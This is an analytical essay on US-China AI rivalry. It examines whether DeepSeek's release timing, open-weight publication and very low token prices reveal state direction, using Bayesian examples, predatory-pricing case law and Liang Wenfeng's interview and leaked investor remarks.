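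Mao's accusation had some basis. Three weeks before the restrictions, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a technological lead as possible in certain fields. Graylin adds that controls officials had presented as narrow later spread to chipmaking machines, design software, memory and chemicals. Chinese observers could reasonably infer that Washington wanted to slow China's progress in AI. The broader claim that Washington wants to stop China's growth needs further evidence.

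DeepSeek's success did not lead Chinese commentators to reconsider American aims. In Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app—it's a strategic turning point*, Graham and Singer (2025) report that Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times*, said American sanctions had "failed to block China's progress". Pan Helin, an expert with China's industry ministry, saw DeepSeek as proof that the country could choose its own technological path. Graham and Singer point out that state media left out DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips that complied with the American rules, a fact that is hard to reconcile with a total blockade.

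American demonstrations have had effects in China that their makers probably did not intend. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Professors who had advised the Chinese government later told *The New York Times* that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. DeepMind was demonstrating its research, but Patell and Guest noted that Chinese military analysts treated the laboratory as an extension of American power.

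The evidence is weakest on how Chinese analysts interpret American companies' safety warnings. The closest example is a *Global Times* article that described a security firm's test of K3 as part of an American effort against Chinese models. It shows that at least one Chinese outlet saw a safety finding as a competitive move, but not what Chinese leaders privately think of Anthropic's or OpenAI's warnings.

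Most of these statements were public, and the people who made them may have been trying to impress Chinese readers as much as to describe American aims. Hu is a prominent commentator who no longer edits the newspaper. Graham and Singer nevertheless treat the views of a handful of commentators as what "Beijing believes", and write that China has sent the world a "stark message". An American reader could mistake several people's opinions for a position announced by the Chinese leadership.

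Both sides also find it hard to see themselves as threatening. Jervis suggested that actors who don't hide their intentions tend to assume others perceive them accurately. He quotes Thomas Sanderson, a former senior British diplomat, who wrote in 1907 that to a foreigner the British Empire must look like a giant "with gouty fingers and toes stretching in every direction", screaming whenever anyone came near. Few of his colleagues could imagine anyone seeing Britain that way. American officials who regard chip controls as obviously defensive may have similar trouble.

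### When suspicion is reasonable

Defenders of suspicion can reply that an analyst's job is to worry, and that missing a real threat could do far more harm than a false alarm. Jervis accepted much of this. He thought that states generally see each other as more hostile than they are, but that correcting this tendency might not serve leaders' interests. They have to weigh how harmful each mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

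The severity of a threat can justify precautions even when the threat is unlikely, but it doesn't make the threat more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival government is racing for a decisive military lead in AI. Keeping the rival's models out of defence networks means a loss of 1 unit, and leaving them in means a loss of 50 if the government is racing. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 2%, so the analyst can recommend it while thinking that the rival is probably not racing.

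If the analyst reports 60% to make the case for the precaution more persuasive, other officials will use the same figure for other decisions. In the earlier illustration, where 50% was the dividing line, a government should stay out of a race at 10% and join it at 60%. The exaggeration did no harm in the decision about defence networks, but here it would help to start an arms race.

Precautions also differ in how threatening they look to a rival. Chinese leaders are unlikely to feel threatened if the Pentagon refuses to run Chinese software, since they would probably do the same. But Katzke and Futerman warn that a nuclear-armed rival might see a national programme to build AGI first as a threat to its survival, and attack the data centres before the programme could succeed. A government that wanted the programme only as a precaution would have to weigh that risk against the protection it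 expected to gain.

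## Do open-weight releases show a state's plan or a company's business choice?

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Within weeks, commentators had suggested three hidden purposes for the release: a Chinese influence operation, a scheme to profit from a fall in American shares, and a political message to the new administration. Later evidence, including two accounts by founder Liang Wenfeng of why DeepSeek gives its models away, helps to check these claims.

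### What people claimed about R1

Mark Green, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, called R1 "another digital arm of the Chinese Communist Party", according to *With China's DeepSeek, US tech fears red threat* (Jammot, 2025). Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur who supports Trump, made the narrower suggestion that people were amplifying DeepSeek's success to undermine Trump's policies. Some evidence bearing on Luckey's suggestion soon emerged when Graphika, a New York company that analyses online activity, found that Chinese state and pro-China accounts had celebrated the release. *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, a Reuters story in Business Recorder, adds that diplomats, embassies and state media took part, days before American technology shares fell.

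The finding shows that Chinese officials wanted foreigners to notice R1 once it existed. It is poor evidence that they were behind the release, because embassies celebrate national successes whether or not their governments contributed to them. The celebration came before shares fell, but this adds little evidence because the fall came a week after the release, which left time for almost any prompt celebration.

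GovCIO Media's *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon*, an opinion article, sets out the influence theory at greater length. It lists the parts of an "information weapon package", such as advertising a misleadingly low cost, giving the model away and using American influencers to spread alarm. It also fits the episode to a six-stage model from Chinese military research, which runs from identifying an audience and attracting its attention to measuring how far its views have shifted, but almost any story that moved the markets would fit these stages. The writer says the article does not suggest that China intended an attack and accepts that no direct evidence points to one, so despite its title, the article is about effects rather than intent.

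In *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, Minevich repeated social-media posts alleging that High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bet $600 million to $800 million against American shares. If so, Minevich wrote, it could have made $6 billion to $8 billion in a day. The idea wasn't absurd, since a hedge fund that owned an AI laboratory would have known when a model was coming out. But Minevich named no trader, broker or document, and the sums don't fit a simple short sale, in which a fund sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Nvidia fell 17%, so shorting $800 million of its shares would have earned about $136 million. Making ten times the stake would have taken options or a great deal of borrowing.

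The dates also fit badly with the idea that someone traded on the release. Mok explains in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that DeepSeek had published its famously low training cost in December 2024, in a report on an earlier model. Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, more than a month after that report and a week after R1's release, and regained about 9% the next day. Anyone trading on the release would have had to foresee that investors would show little reaction for a week and then panic. Nobody has published evidence of such a trade.

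Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the most serious of the claims in *What's behind the DeepSeek freakout?* (2025). He called the technology "legitimate and impressive" but the timing of its release "politically motivated", and saw an attempt to change the political narrative under a new president. The precedent he had in mind was a Huawei phone that went on sale while an American cabinet member was visiting China in 2023. DeepSeek also had a possible motive, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that American bans on advanced chips were the company's main problem, and Trump had just ordered a review of export restrictions.

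But a planner hoping to loosen the chip controls would have been taking a risk, because an impressive Chinese model could equally persuade Washington to tighten them. Mok cites early reports that officials were considering a ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip still on sale in China. Allen's later CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, concluded that the controls could still play a critical role if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling.

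### What a launch date can show

Suppose an analyst lists twelve notable political dates a year, such as summits, elections, official visits and new export rules, and counts a release as suspicious if it falls within three days of one. Those windows cover 84 days, or 23% of the year, so nearly one release in four would look suspicious by chance. If a state that chose the date would release inside a window 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3.9. A release inside a window would then raise the probability that the state chose the date from, say, 10% to 30%.

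That is a worthwhile shift, but the calculation holds only if the analyst lists the dates in advance. Commentators on R1 could connect it with several dates. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) connected it with the American government's rule on the global spread of AI chips, which came out on 13 January. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project was announced on 21 January, and Lunar New Year fell on 29 January. If the analyst would accept any of thirty dates, their windows could cover up to 58% of the year. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 1.6, and the 10% suspicion would rise only to 15%.

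A defender of Allen's view could reply that R1 came out on inauguration day itself, and that twelve single days make up only 3.3% of the year. But inauguration day was a poor day to seek attention, since American journalists were busy with the ceremony and the stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday. If a state planner would have picked that exact day one time in ten, the date is about three times as likely under a state plan as by chance, and a 10% suspicion becomes 25%. Companies don't choose dates at random either. Chinese developers often hurry to finish work before Lunar New Year, and Moonshot announced a reasoning model on the same day as R1. If the holiday made a late-January launch twice as likely as usual, the ratio would halve and the suspicion would rise only to about 14%.

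Liang also attended a symposium that day with China's premier, Li Qiang, which is good evidence that senior officials had noticed DeepSeek. The symposium's organisers probably invited him before R1 came out, though, and the invitation doesn't show who picked the release date.

The precedent Allen cites, Huawei's release of the Mate 60 Pro, is stronger evidence of deliberate timing. Huawei put the phone on sale without the usual launch event on 29 August 2023, during a four-day visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Her department ran the export controls meant to keep Huawei from obtaining advanced processors, and the phone's processor was the most advanced China had yet made. These facts are much more likely if somebody wanted Raimondo to notice than if nobody did, though Huawei also had a commercial reason to hurry, because Apple was about to unveil a new iPhone.

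Even if the date was meant as a message, that doesn't show whether the state or the company sent it. Huawei had been under American sanctions since 2019 and had its own reasons to embarrass the Commerce Department. Mok notes that many people consider Huawei's chip work state-backed, but thinks the state is unlikely to have planned DeepSeek's rise in the same way. The comparison with Huawei is therefore weaker evidence about DeepSeek than the similar dates suggest.

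In the United States, too, the timing of a release could by itself suggest that a company was following government instructions. OpenAI published two open-weight models less than two weeks after the White House's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models in July 2025, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the project in March.

K3's launch on the eve of Xi Jinping's conference speech in July 2026 raises the same problem. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America visited Moonshot's stand and described it as relatively bare in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Visitors who followed the company on social media had a chance to win free use of the model. That looks more like a small company's marketing than a state showcase, though the company may also have hoped to please officials.

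### Five explanations for open weights

Even a sound inference from a release date would explain only the timing of a release, not why the company published at all. At least five explanations for that decision are possible, and each leads to some predictions that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Attracting users and talent | Companies publish their methods as well as their weights, and earn money from some of the people who could have run the model themselves |
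| Scarce computing power | Companies short of chips publish, companies with plenty do not, and a company closes its models once it has enough chips |
| Undercutting rivals' paid models | A company is glad for anyone to serve its model as cheaply as possible |
| National prestige | Companies publish their very best models, even when lesser ones would bring in enough customers |
| State direction | Companies in very different commercial positions publish together, and those that refuse suffer for it |

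The best-supported motive is the wish to attract users and talent. After Moonshot published its K2 model in 2025, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that openness did not help improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant on K2. Alibaba profits less directly. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that companies that only build models struggle to make money from open ones, unlike companies such as his that also sell cloud computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit a significant part of this to developers who build on its free Qwen models and rent its servers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes a similar pattern at DeepSeek, where business customers pay for access to models they could legally run for free.

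Scarce computing power explains some companies' open releases better than others. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, but serving it takes more chips as users are added. Export controls may therefore leave a company with a good model that it can't serve widely. Kyle Chan thought Moonshot was solving this problem by giving K3 away. Kotasthane and colleagues reject chip scarcity as the main explanation. They point out that Alibaba has China's largest cloud infrastructure but publishes more open models than anyone, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to charge for access first. They also cite reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers.

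These objections are weaker than they look. Alibaba rents out computing, so free models bring it customers that a company with no servers to rent wouldn't gain. Idle capacity is little use to a start-up that can't afford it, and Kotasthane and colleagues themselves mention pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise their rates. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after K3's launch, which shows that at least one developer did run short of computing. Scarcity may well have influenced Moonshot's releases, even though it can't explain Alibaba's.

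Undercutting rivals is hard to separate from attracting users, because a company's new users often come from its competitors. The undercutting theory is distinct in claiming that a company gives away its own product to destroy the price of a rival's. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, applied this idea to an American company in 2023, arguing that Meta could use Llama to deprive its competitors of their advantage. A Chinese company with this main aim should welcome outsiders who serve its model for less than it charges, since their lower prices reduce what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge. Liang reportedly told investors that he sets DeepSeek's prices low enough that outside companies can't make money by hosting its models. Those low prices still hurt American rivals, but they also keep paying customers with DeepSeek, as a company protecting its own sales would want.

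Prestige can matter to a founder as well as to a government. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that China should become a contributor to technology instead of "freeriding". He thought DeepSeek had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator. A founder can feel such patriotism without instructions from anyone. Enthusiasm from state institutions is easier to document after R1 than before it. In a 2025 special issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, for example, researchers cited DeepSeek's success as a reason to build a national open-source system for AI.

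Kotasthane and colleagues call the Chinese practice of releasing open weights "overdetermined", meaning that there are more than enough reasons to explain it, so a release alone can't show which reason led a company to do it. Asking the person who made the decision may help, if that person is willing to say.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

The 2024 interview is useful partly because Liang gave it to a Chinese business publication six months before R1, when American politicians were not yet accusing DeepSeek of anything. He said that the company lost nothing by publishing papers and models, that engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work, and that a closed model gave only temporary protection from competitors. He said his real advantage was a team that kept learning, and he promised not to switch to closed models. He also said that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war in China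 and that its competitors' reaction had surprised him.

The other account is a leaked document that appears to be a transcript of a nearly four-hour online talk Liang gave to investors in May 2026. It spread across Chinese social media in July. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, that institutional investors in DeepSeek had confirmed its contents. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek itself had not officially confirmed it.

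DeepSeek's reaction suggests that the document is at least partly genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended a second funding round, worth at least 10 billion yuan, partly because online reports of Liang's remarks frustrated him. A forgery might have angered him too, but a company would be more likely to interrupt such a deal if one of its investors had leaked confidential remarks.

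The published accounts of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting are more reliable for the gist than for the exact wording. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, warns that speech-recognition software produced the text, that AI then tidied it, and that it doesn't mark who is speaking. In one passage, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession to others, which makes no sense in context. In 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a separate collection of the remarks on the news site ifeng, he says that open source is the concession. An analyst who relied on a single sentence of the Huxiu text could report the opposite of what he meant.

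In these accounts, Liang told investors that openness was part of the company's vision and also good for business. He thought AI might one day make up a tenth of the world economy, and that any company trying to keep all of it would fail. He also thought sharing would improve DeepSeek's chances of reaching AGI. He was not worried about competitors running his models, because few had both the skill and the will to do so cheaply. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he said DeepSeek would not publish a weaker version while keeping a stronger one for itself.

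Liang's remarks support the importance of talent. He said that the one interest he could not give up was a stable team, and that giving things away made his employees proud and kept them together. He called computing power the main gap between China and the United States, but explained the open weights in terms of vision and commercial advantage. He knew that price cuts were bad for his competitors, which gives some support to the undercutting theory, though a company can foresee that harm without aiming at it. According to *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service Yicai, Liang said that DeepSeek's sudden fame around Lunar New Year 2025 was not planned at all. If he was telling the truth, this counts against all three stories about R1, but he would probably have said the same if he had planned it.

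The evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek is mixed. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", according to an unofficial translation published by The Low Down as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Yet the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state body, put about 980 million yuan into that fundraising round. This was only about 2% of the money raised, while Liang put in about 40% himself. His remark is compatible with the fund's investment, because he was explaining why DeepSeek needed revenue, and an investor's stake isn't a subsidy. The fund invested more than a year after R1, so its stake can't explain why DeepSeek published that model. ChinaTalk thinks Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion, citing phrases such as "historic mission", and advises against taking the "single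 cent" remark literally.

Neither account proves what Liang wanted. In 2024 he was speaking in public and needed to recruit researchers, who he said were attracted by openness. In 2026 he was asking investors for money. He told journalists that open source was more about culture than commerce, and told investors that it helped the business, so each audience heard the reason it was likely to find more appealing. Agreement between the two accounts is also weaker evidence than agreement between two witnesses, because Liang had much the same interests both times.

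One detail in the leaked minutes suggests that Liang was not speaking for a foreign audience. ChinaTalk reports that he said DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips that American rules forbid it to buy. He is unlikely to have said that in front of American officials, so the remark makes the minutes more believable as a record of a private conversation. But he could have been frank about chips and still described his motives too favorably.

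DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's later conduct is a better check on his stated intent. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially, so he has kept his promise not to close them. But he also said in 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and by June 2026 it had raised more than 50 billion yuan and was preparing to list its shares. Sinocism (2026) carries a Chinese commentary that describes the fundraising as a break with his former principles. Investors who want a return may eventually press him to stop releasing open weights too, so even a sincere statement of intent from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

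### Companies that kept their models closed

Liang told investors that openness was DeepSeek's original intention, whereas Zhipu's open releases had a feeling of being forced. By "forced" he more likely meant that competition had left Zhipu little choice than that officials had insisted. Either way, he was describing a competitor's motives.

Several Chinese companies have kept important models closed. ByteDance kept the weights of the models behind its popular chatbot, Doubao, private. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones, but Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had changed the market. Moonshot also moved toward open weights that year. In early 2026, Alibaba held back its strongest models while continuing to publish others.

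A general order to publish would not easily explain these differences. They are also evidence against prestige as the main motive, since Alibaba withheld the models that would have impressed foreigners most. An analyst who thinks Beijing assigned some companies to publish and others to stay closed would need separate evidence, such as a document assigning the roles.

Meta's case shows that a company can adopt openness and abandon it without a government's help. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its income. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, citing new safety concerns, and Meta has since kept its leading Muse models closed. Kotasthane and colleagues, who still count Meta among the open developers, use it as evidence that openness doesn't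 depend on a shortage of chips. Their point holds despite the reversal, because Meta had plenty of chips both when it opened its models and when it closed them.

Meta's decision also complicates the common idea that companies publish their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. Yang made roughly this prediction in 2024, and the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee has said that Chinese companies share because they can't win with closed models. But Meta closed its best models while still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Being behind may make openness attractive, but a company with a new product to sell may decide its model is worth protecting.

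Other Western companies have moved towards openness. In 2024 Liang's interviewer cited the French company Mistral as one that had gone from open to closed, but in late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI. Amazon had an obvious commercial reason to appeal to customers who distrust Chinese software, and Chinese companies can have similar reasons for using patriotic language. Yet if a Chinese company had advertised a model as its country's answer to American AI, many observers in Washington would have assumed the state was behind it.

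### Ordered, rewarded, permitted or not yet stopped

"State direction" covers several different things a government might do. Each requires different evidence, and a release would reveal something different about the government's aims in each case.

| The state's part | What would show it | What the release then says about the state's aims |
|---|---|---|
| It orders the company to publish | A dated instruction, or penalties for companies that refuse | The state wanted this release |
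| It rewards publication | Money, chips or honours that closed developers can't get | The state likes such releases, but the company might have published anyway |
| It permits publication | An official review that covered the weights | Officials saw no serious objection |
| It has not yet stopped publication | No decision, or a discussion about making one | Very little, since officials may not have noticed, agreed or acted |

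R1 probably belongs in the last row. No evidence has emerged that the state ordered the release or promised a reward for it beforehand. The security assessment Chinese regulators require covers services offered to the public, so passing it doesn't amount to official approval for foreigners to download the weights. Liang's presence at the premier's symposium might count as an honour, but the honour may have been for building good models rather than for giving them away.

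Much Chinese support for AI raises the same difficulty. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model. If closed developers can claim the same vouchers, the vouchers reward AI development in general and give no reason to publish. They may still make publication more likely, since a company that has spent less on a model can more easily afford to give it away. The state would then have helped cause the release without intending to. Analysts looking for rewards for publishing should therefore check whether companies lose the benefit when they close a model.

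Companies that keep their models closed are especially informative about whether the state has ordered companies to publish. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the state orders companies to publish, 25% that it rewards them for publishing, 30% that it merely permits them to, and 40% that it has not yet decided anything. Suppose also that a company would publish 95% of the time under orders, 75% of the time for a reward, and 60% of the time otherwise. One open release raises the probability of orders from 5% to about 7%. The analyst then sees a large company keep its best model closed without any visible punishment. If that would happen 10% of the time under orders, 40% with rewards, and 50% otherwise, the probability of orders falls below 2%, while the probability of rewards is about 26%, close to where it started. The calculation assumes that the state treats all companies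 alike, which may not be true of companies with close government ties.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce had been consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should remain free to download Chinese models. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the report and expect gradual restrictions to begin in late 2028. They think Beijing could coordinate a handful of large developers far more easily than the hundreds that existed when the boom began. If the report is accurate, officials had not settled on open weights as a permanent policy. A government that had ordered the releases might also consult companies while reconsidering its plan, but this kind of consultation is more likely from one that had let companies decide and was now considering whether to step in.

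## What does a very low price say about a developer's aims?

In early August 2026, DeepSeek charged 87 cents for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro, its flagship model. (Tokens are the word fragments that developers use to measure and bill a model's work.) Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5, a stronger model. A low price can have ordinary causes, and several may operate at once, though some people who see a gap like that suspect the cheaper company of selling at a loss to ruin its competitors.

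| Possible cause | What the developer hopes for | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | An ordinary profit on each sale | Unconnected companies can run the same model at a similar price |
| Promotion | Customers who stay when the price goes up | The discount is short, or comes just before a fundraising |
| Price war among domestic rivals | To keep customers from leaving for a neighbour | Cuts follow a domestic competitor's within days |
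| Subsidy | To use, or to please, whoever pays | Losses on each sale that an outside funder covers |
| Driving out competitors | To charge more once they have gone | Losses on each sale, and a way to keep prices high later |

All five predict a low price, so the price alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Two tests from competition law

Judges have long had to decide whether a company is cutting prices to compete or to destroy a rival. Lawyers call the latter predatory pricing. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), two American television makers accused a group of Japanese companies of conspiring for about twenty years to charge high prices in Japan and use the profits to sell at a loss in the United States until the American industry collapsed.

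The US Supreme Court found this implausible by five votes to four. The conspirators would have had to bear losses for decades and then keep prices high for long enough to recover them, while any newcomer could spoil the plan by charging less. After all that time, two American companies, Zenith and RCA, still had the largest shares of the American market, and the majority thought such a long failure was strong evidence against a conspiracy. The majority required the plaintiffs to produce evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the Japanese companies had acted independently, which is in effect a demand for diagnostic evidence. The four dissenting justices objected that the majority had replaced the plaintiffs' expert evidence with its own economic theory.

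Later events gave the plaintiffs' fears some support. In 1995 the South Korean company LG took control of Zenith, the last major American-owned television maker. But televisions kept getting cheaper, so nobody collected the high prices that were supposed to repay the alleged conspirators.

*Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993) set out two tests for predatory pricing claims. The below-cost test requires a plaintiff to show that the seller's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs, and the recoupment test requires showing that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses by charging more later. Liggett, a small cigarette maker that sold cheap unbranded cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own unbranded cigarettes at a loss to force the price of such cigarettes back up. The Court accepted that a jury could find both the losses and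 the hostile intent. Liggett still lost, because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market and could not have kept prices high without the cooperation of its larger competitors.

Judges are cautious because a mistaken verdict punishes a company for charging less, which is what competition is supposed to produce. If two in every 100 deep price cuts were predatory, and juries condemned 90% of those and 10% of the rest, they would condemn about two predatory cuts and ten legitimate ones. The *Matsushita* majority thought predatory pricing was rare enough to make such mistakes a real danger, writing that these schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

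An analyst can borrow the courts' tests, but to answer a question about intent. A court asks whether the seller could have harmed consumers, and Brown & Williamson escaped liability even though a jury could have found that it meant to. If a low price fails the recoupment test, predation would have been a bad plan. A competent company is therefore less likely to have had that plan, though it still might have.

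European courts give intent more weight. In *AKZO* (1991), the European Court of Justice presumed abuse when a dominant company priced below average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with each extra sale. Prices above that level but below average total cost, which also includes fixed costs, were unlawful if they were part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. AKZO, a Dutch chemicals company, had directly threatened a small British rival with price cuts, which is much stronger evidence of intent than the prices themselves.

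### Why predation can make sense

Much of American judges' scepticism about predatory pricing came from economists such as John McGee, who argued in 1958 that a company could usually buy a rival for less than it would cost to ruin one. Later economists replied that the practice can be profitable.

One reason for a very low price is reputation, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, modelled in 1982. Suppose a company faces a possible challenger in each of ten markets, loses 3 by cutting prices to fight the first, and earns 2 more in every market that a challenger avoids. If the first fight frightens off the other nine, the company gains 18 for a loss of 3. As long as challengers think the company might always fight, it has a reason to fight early to keep them worried, even if it dislikes losing money.

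Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein described another reason for very low prices in 1990. A start-up's investors often keep funding it only if its results are good, so a richer competitor can cut prices until the results look poor and the investors withdraw. This theory suits AI because most developers depend on outside money. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's low prices raised questions about the planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

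But a predator has to be able to outlast its target. The Information put DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, or about $71 million. *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026), a Korean-language article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Microsoft alone took in $24.1 billion from business related to OpenAI in its 2026 financial year. DeepSeek would probably have run out of money first, unless somebody much richer was funding it.

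### The price cut of May 2024

DeepSeek first became known for its prices in May 2024, when it released V2 and charged one yuan, about 14 American cents, for a million tokens. The Chinese article that ChinaTalk translated put this at about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had worked out its costs and added a small profit. A separate translation, The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), gives his principle as "neither to sell at a loss nor to seek excessive profits".

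His account had some technical support. DeepSeek had redesigned the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text, and the new design used 5% to 13% of the memory the usual one needed. DeepSeek published the method, so competitors could check whether it worked. A company planning to sell at a loss would have had less need to make its model cheap to run.

Liang said that Zhipu followed DeepSeek within five days, but only on an entry-level product. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their prices. He believed the large companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had done in earlier contests for users. If he was right, DeepSeek charged little because its costs had fallen, while its competitors charged similar prices because they were afraid of losing customers.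 He had an interest in saying so, because this made DeepSeek look more efficient than companies many times its size.

This price war is poor evidence of an attack on American companies, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in mainland China and the companies that lost sales were Chinese.

Another round of price cuts began in May 2026, when DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) lists the cuts that followed, including up to 99% by the phone maker Xiaomi and up to 97.5% by Tencent's cloud business, which was selling DeepSeek's own models. Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) saw companies using discounts to capture market share. DeepSeek had another motive for a promotion because it was seeking its first outside investors (Caixin, *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms*, 2026).

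### The 545% figure

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day's operation of its V3 and R1 models. These figures allow a rough test of whether DeepSeek priced the models below cost, and The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* gives all the numbers needed to redo the calculations.

DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, and assumed that renting a chip cost $2 an hour. That put the day's cost at 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072. To estimate revenue, DeepSeek applied R1's prices to every token it processed. Cached input, which its servers had already stored, had the lowest price.

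| Type of token | Quantity | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input (56.3% of all input) | 342.3 billion | $0.14 | $47,923 |
| Other input | 265.7 billion | $0.55 | $146,133 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |

These sum to $561,976, which differs slightly from DeepSeek's total of $562,027 because of rounding. Subtracting the cost from DeepSeek's total leaves $474,955, or 545% of the cost.

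Many readers took DeepSeek's 545% figure for a profit margin, which is normally a share of revenue and can't exceed 100%. By that measure, the margin was 84.5%. ChinaTalk wrote that R1 earned DeepSeek $562,027 on an average day, but the company had called that sum theoretical and said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 cost users less than R1, the app and website were free, and customers got a discount at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* adds that users would have sent fewer requests if all of them had paid R1's price. The calculation also left out the cost of research and training.

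DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of its theoretical revenue to cover the assumed cost of renting chips. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because it didn't say how many tokens went to paying customers. But serving those customers was almost certainly profitable, since the theoretical revenue would have been more than three times the cost even if chips had rented for $4 an hour.

A month earlier, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, had concluded that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain market share. They also noted that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was cheaper than R1, and thought Google was unlikely to be selling at cost. Few commentators accused Google of trying to destroy the American AI industry with its lower price.

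### Recovering the cost in ten months

Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek sets its prices so that its equipment pays for itself in ten months, according to the leaked transcript summarised in 李 and 温 (2026), *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*. He described this as a sixfold profit. If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times its cost, so five-sixths of the revenue (83.3%) is profit before other expenses.

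The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was 82.9%. This figure closely matches the rule, which makes the rule more believable. However, the figure came from unnamed people, and 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋*, searched for a public recording behind the transcript and found none.

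Liang also said he didn't charge more because, if DeepSeek aimed for a hundredfold profit, another company could run the same open-weight model for a twentyfold profit and take its customers. Economists call it limit pricing when a seller keeps its price low enough to make entry unattractive. This strategy is aimed at competitors, but the seller still makes money on every sale, so it doesn't require a wealthy backer.

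Liang told the investors that demand would hardly change if the price rose by half or even doubled. A company interested only in this year's profit would then have raised it. Liang said he expected Chinese AI to be systematically cheaper, like many other Chinese goods, and that cheap models could also be larger, because an efficient design gets more out of scarce chips. These are reasons to want low costs whatever happens to OpenAI.

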